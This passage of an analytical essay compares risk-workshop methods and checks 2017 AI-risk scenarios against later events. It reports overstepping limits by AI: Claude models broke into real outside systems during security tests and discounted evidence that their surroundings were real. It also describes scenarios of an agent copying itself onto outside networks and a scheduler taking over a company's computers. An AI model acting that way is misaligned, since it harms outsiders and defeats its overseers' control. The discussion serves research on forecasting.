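The failure-modes group gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of the 12 had a full match on the what-if list, and seven, including writing down the wrong dose, had no match at all. Yet all five people in the what-if workshop said afterwards that it had found the most serious hazards. Their confidence fits the fault-tree results, since they couldn't notice that hazards were missing if they had never seen them.

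Potts and colleagues used capture-recapture, counting partial matches as half, to estimate that about 190 risks existed. On the same count, the two workshops together found about 110 different risks, or 58% of that total, and each alone found little more than a third. The estimate is rough because the two researchers who matched the lists agreed only moderately at first. It is probably also too low, as it would be for any two teams with similar backgrounds.

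The failure-modes group found more risks, but it had three times as long and the groups had different members, so the comparison doesn't show that one method is better. Potts and colleagues cite a study by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups applied the same method to the same process. Those groups also had few risks in common, and they rated the shared ones differently. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from who is in the group.

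According to the service's records, staff had already investigated several serious incidents, and their findings pointed to poor communication with other services, especially family doctors, as a key problem. Both workshops almost ignored it. The diagram covered only work under the clinic's own control, so the facilitators never reached the handover of patients between organisations. The failure-modes group did bring up whether patients understood their treatment, but set the topic aside because it didn't fit the method's steps.

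Agreement between the workshops did not prevent this. Each group listed five risks for the step in which the pharmacist tests the patient's blood, and four of them matched fully across the two lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles.

An AI company could easily make the same mistake. A group working from a diagram of the companion's development, from training data to release, would find the filter that reacts only to questions but miss the pharmacy whose text message went unread. The organiser can reduce the problem by drawing the diagram around the user and reading complaints and incident reports before deciding what the session will cover.

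### Acting out a conflict

Psychologists and forecasters can test a method against known answers by using real cases that participants don't recognise. The 2016 experiment on torpedo fuses tested pre-mortems this way. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, did the same for role-play. Role-play resembles the part of threatcasting where a group retells events from the adversary's side.

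Green chose six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Some people read a description and picked the most likely decision from a list, as did game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. Other people acted out the conflict in groups, and Green counted each group's decision as its forecast. In the nurses' dispute, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. Most groups took between 45 minutes and an hour, but Green stopped two groups that had not reached an agreement after an hour and a half.

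| Conflict | Guessing at random | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand support from a government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer proposes a sales partnership | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company decides whether to buy new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's board considers a disputed drug | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
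| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Most of the role-players were students with no special knowledge, so expertise can't explain their success. Green argues that they did well because acting out a conflict recreates more of it than reading about it does. In the nurses' case, role-players hear the refusal and have to answer it, whereas readers have to imagine how the managers will react.

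Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the design favoured the game theorists and that their small gain over unaided judgement might not be real. Later results support his doubt about the gain. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, used eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. Game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using unaided judgement 32% and role-players 62%. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, also used eight conflicts and found that experts using unaided judgement did little better than novices.

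These results don't show that role-play helps people find new scenarios, because every participant chose from a list that already contained the right answer. The conflicts also involved a few parties with a lot at stake. Role-play is of little use for the scenario in which a man stops taking his epilepsy tablets, because it involves no bargaining.

Role-play could help decide one step in a scenario. Suppose a griefbot company discovers that fraudsters have planted investment tips in its product. It could warn every user, fix the fault quietly or switch the product off. A workshop could cast participants as the chief executive, the lawyer, an engineer and a bank's fraud officer, and run the meeting several times with different people. If most groups choose the quiet fix, the organiser has reason to include it in the scenario as a failed safeguard.

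The organiser also has to be willing to believe the result. Green describes a New Zealand electricity company whose executives role-played rival generators before the government split up the industry. They ignored the result because it was so different from what they expected the market to do. A manager later said that the exercise had predicted the future. People remember such a case because the exercise proved right, so it only illustrates the point and adds no support to the percentages.

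### Three AI workshops from 2017

Some AI workshops are now old enough for their scenarios to be checked. In February 2017, Arizona State University hosted about 40 scientists, security specialists and policy experts. According to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral, participants first submitted realistic worst-case scenarios set five to 25 years ahead. Small attacking and defending teams then argued over the best ones. The event's briefing, ASU Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), includes scenarios ranging from market manipulation to the loss of human control over health care.

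In May the university hosted the threatcasting session that produced the story of Gill and the super-AI. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017) reports that participants created 22 futures set in 2027, and it includes the raw workbooks. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a two-day workshop held at Oxford in February 2017, according to Gizmodo's *New Report on AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*. The report looks five to ten years ahead, according to BusinessWorld's *Security experts raise the alarm over ‘malicious use’ of AI tech*.

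| Scenario | Workshop or report | Expected | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can produce an email that reads as if a close friend wrote it | ASU Origins Project | 2030 | Happened years early |
| Realistic fake videos show state leaders making inflammatory remarks | Brundage and colleagues | 2023–2028 | Happened; a crude early case in 2022 showed Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender |
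| Automation makes cyberattacks both numerous and effective | Brundage and colleagues | 2023–2028 | Happened in large part |
| A cyber agent acts on outsiders' computers after a misconfiguration | ASU Origins Project | No date | Happened in a close variant |
| A cyber weapon hides, copies itself and decides when to strike | ASU Origins Project | Before 2032 | Happened only in part |
| Criminals use AI to find a bank programmer's secret and blackmail her | Johnson and colleagues | 2027 | Unclear, since victims have reason to keep quiet |
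| Opaque AI advisers govern health care | ASU Origins Project | 2050 | Not yet due |

The strongest official evidence concerns cyberattacks. According to Professional Security's summary, the 2018 report forecast that AI would ease the trade-off between the scale of an attack and its effectiveness. Criminals had previously chosen between sending crude emails to millions of people and tailoring an attack to one company. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents between September and late November 2026. The agency called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This supports the forecast about cost and scale, but the attacks didn't involve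 a weapon that hides and chooses when to strike, because people were directing the agents.

The finding also bears on an argument at Arizona State. The defending team said an AI-driven attack would be easier to detect because it would need so much computing power and communication. The attacking team thought it would be easy to disguise. In 2026 real attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones, so they no longer needed much computing power of their own. The attacking team seems to have had the stronger argument.

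The threatcasting groups misjudged the pace of attacks. In many of their stories an adversary takes years to prepare, and in one, a Russian AI monitors an American military supply chain for a decade. Johnson and colleagues noticed the pattern and asked whether quick cyberattacks would still be possible in 2027. By 2026, attackers had become faster. Asking people to spend a day on one adversary's plan may lead them to imagine patient adversaries.

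The misconfigured agent scenario matches real events most closely in its details. The Arizona State briefing described autonomous agents that defend a "friendly" network. If somebody set the boundary of that network wrongly, the agents could copy themselves to outside computers and act there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

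In both the scenario and the real case, the agents got the boundary wrong and harmed outsiders. However, the real models were attacking as part of a test, whereas the imagined agents were defending a network. Anthropic also found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The briefing attributed the error to a lack of information, so it did not cover the possibility that an agent would have the evidence and carry on.

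### What the workshops missed

Courts and legislators are now considering whether chatbots can harm their own users in ordinary conversation. This possibility appears neither among the six topics at Arizona State nor among the three main threats in *The New Dogs of War*. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups.

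One threatcasting story and the Arizona State briefing both came close to the missing scenario, in which a product hurts someone by agreeing with them and no enemy is behind it, much as in the epilepsy story. In the threatcasting story, a Chinese student in Oregon kills herself, and her sister suspects that a Chinese state programme had manipulated her through her online accounts. In the Arizona State briefing, an AI health adviser learns to steer its patients, but most of them live longer and happier lives.

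As in the clinic, scope explains some of the gap, because Brundage and colleagues considered only malicious use. The technology of the time explains more, since no chatbot in 2017 could hold a conversation that millions of people would want to continue every evening. Workshop participants can vary the events in a story more easily than they can imagine a product that doesn't exist yet.

### Choosing what to check

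Four of the seven scenarios in the table happened wholly or in large part, but that share is not a hit rate, because anyone who picks scenarios in 2026 already knows the news and thinks first of the ones that resemble a headline. If someone finds matches for five of the 22 threatcasting futures and doesn't check the other 17, the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

Some hits were also easy because the events had begun before the workshop. TechCentral noted in 2017 that attempts to sway elections with technology and new kinds of AI cyberattack were already appearing. Such scenarios usefully show that participants were well informed, but they don't show foresight. Matching scenarios loosely to events makes hits even easier. "AI will help criminals" was bound to come true, but the scenario of the blackmailed programmer could fail on any of several details.

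The three efforts don't confirm one another either, because some of the same people contributed to them. Brundage, Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Dario Amodei took part at Arizona State and co-wrote the 2018 report, which has 26 authors. Andrew Maynard attended both Arizona workshops. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked, sent scenarios to Arizona and thanks the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford for input to them. Several of the institute's researchers helped write the 2018 report. When fake videos appear on two of these lists, that may be because the same people wrote both.

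Gaps in public records also distort the check. The Arizona State briefing describes a scheduling program that gives its own tasks top priority until it has taken over a company's computers. If that had happened, the company might have fixed it without telling anyone, and an outsider would wrongly count the scenario as unfulfilled. Anthropic's four cases are available for comparison only because the company published them.

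A fairer check would cover every scenario on a list, set the rule for a match in advance, and have people who took no part in the workshop do the matching. It would also include a control list, such as one written by a well-read person using only newspapers from 2016. If raters found matches for 9 of the 22 threatcasting futures and for 6 of 22 scenarios on the control list, the evidence of the workshop's foresight would be three extra matches. To find misses, a separate team would go through an incident database and count the serious incidents that matched nothing on either list.

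The threatcasting workshop is the best candidate for this check because its workbooks are public and its scenarios are all set in 2027. That year hasn't begun, so researchers still have time to write the rule for matching scenarios to events before they know what happened.
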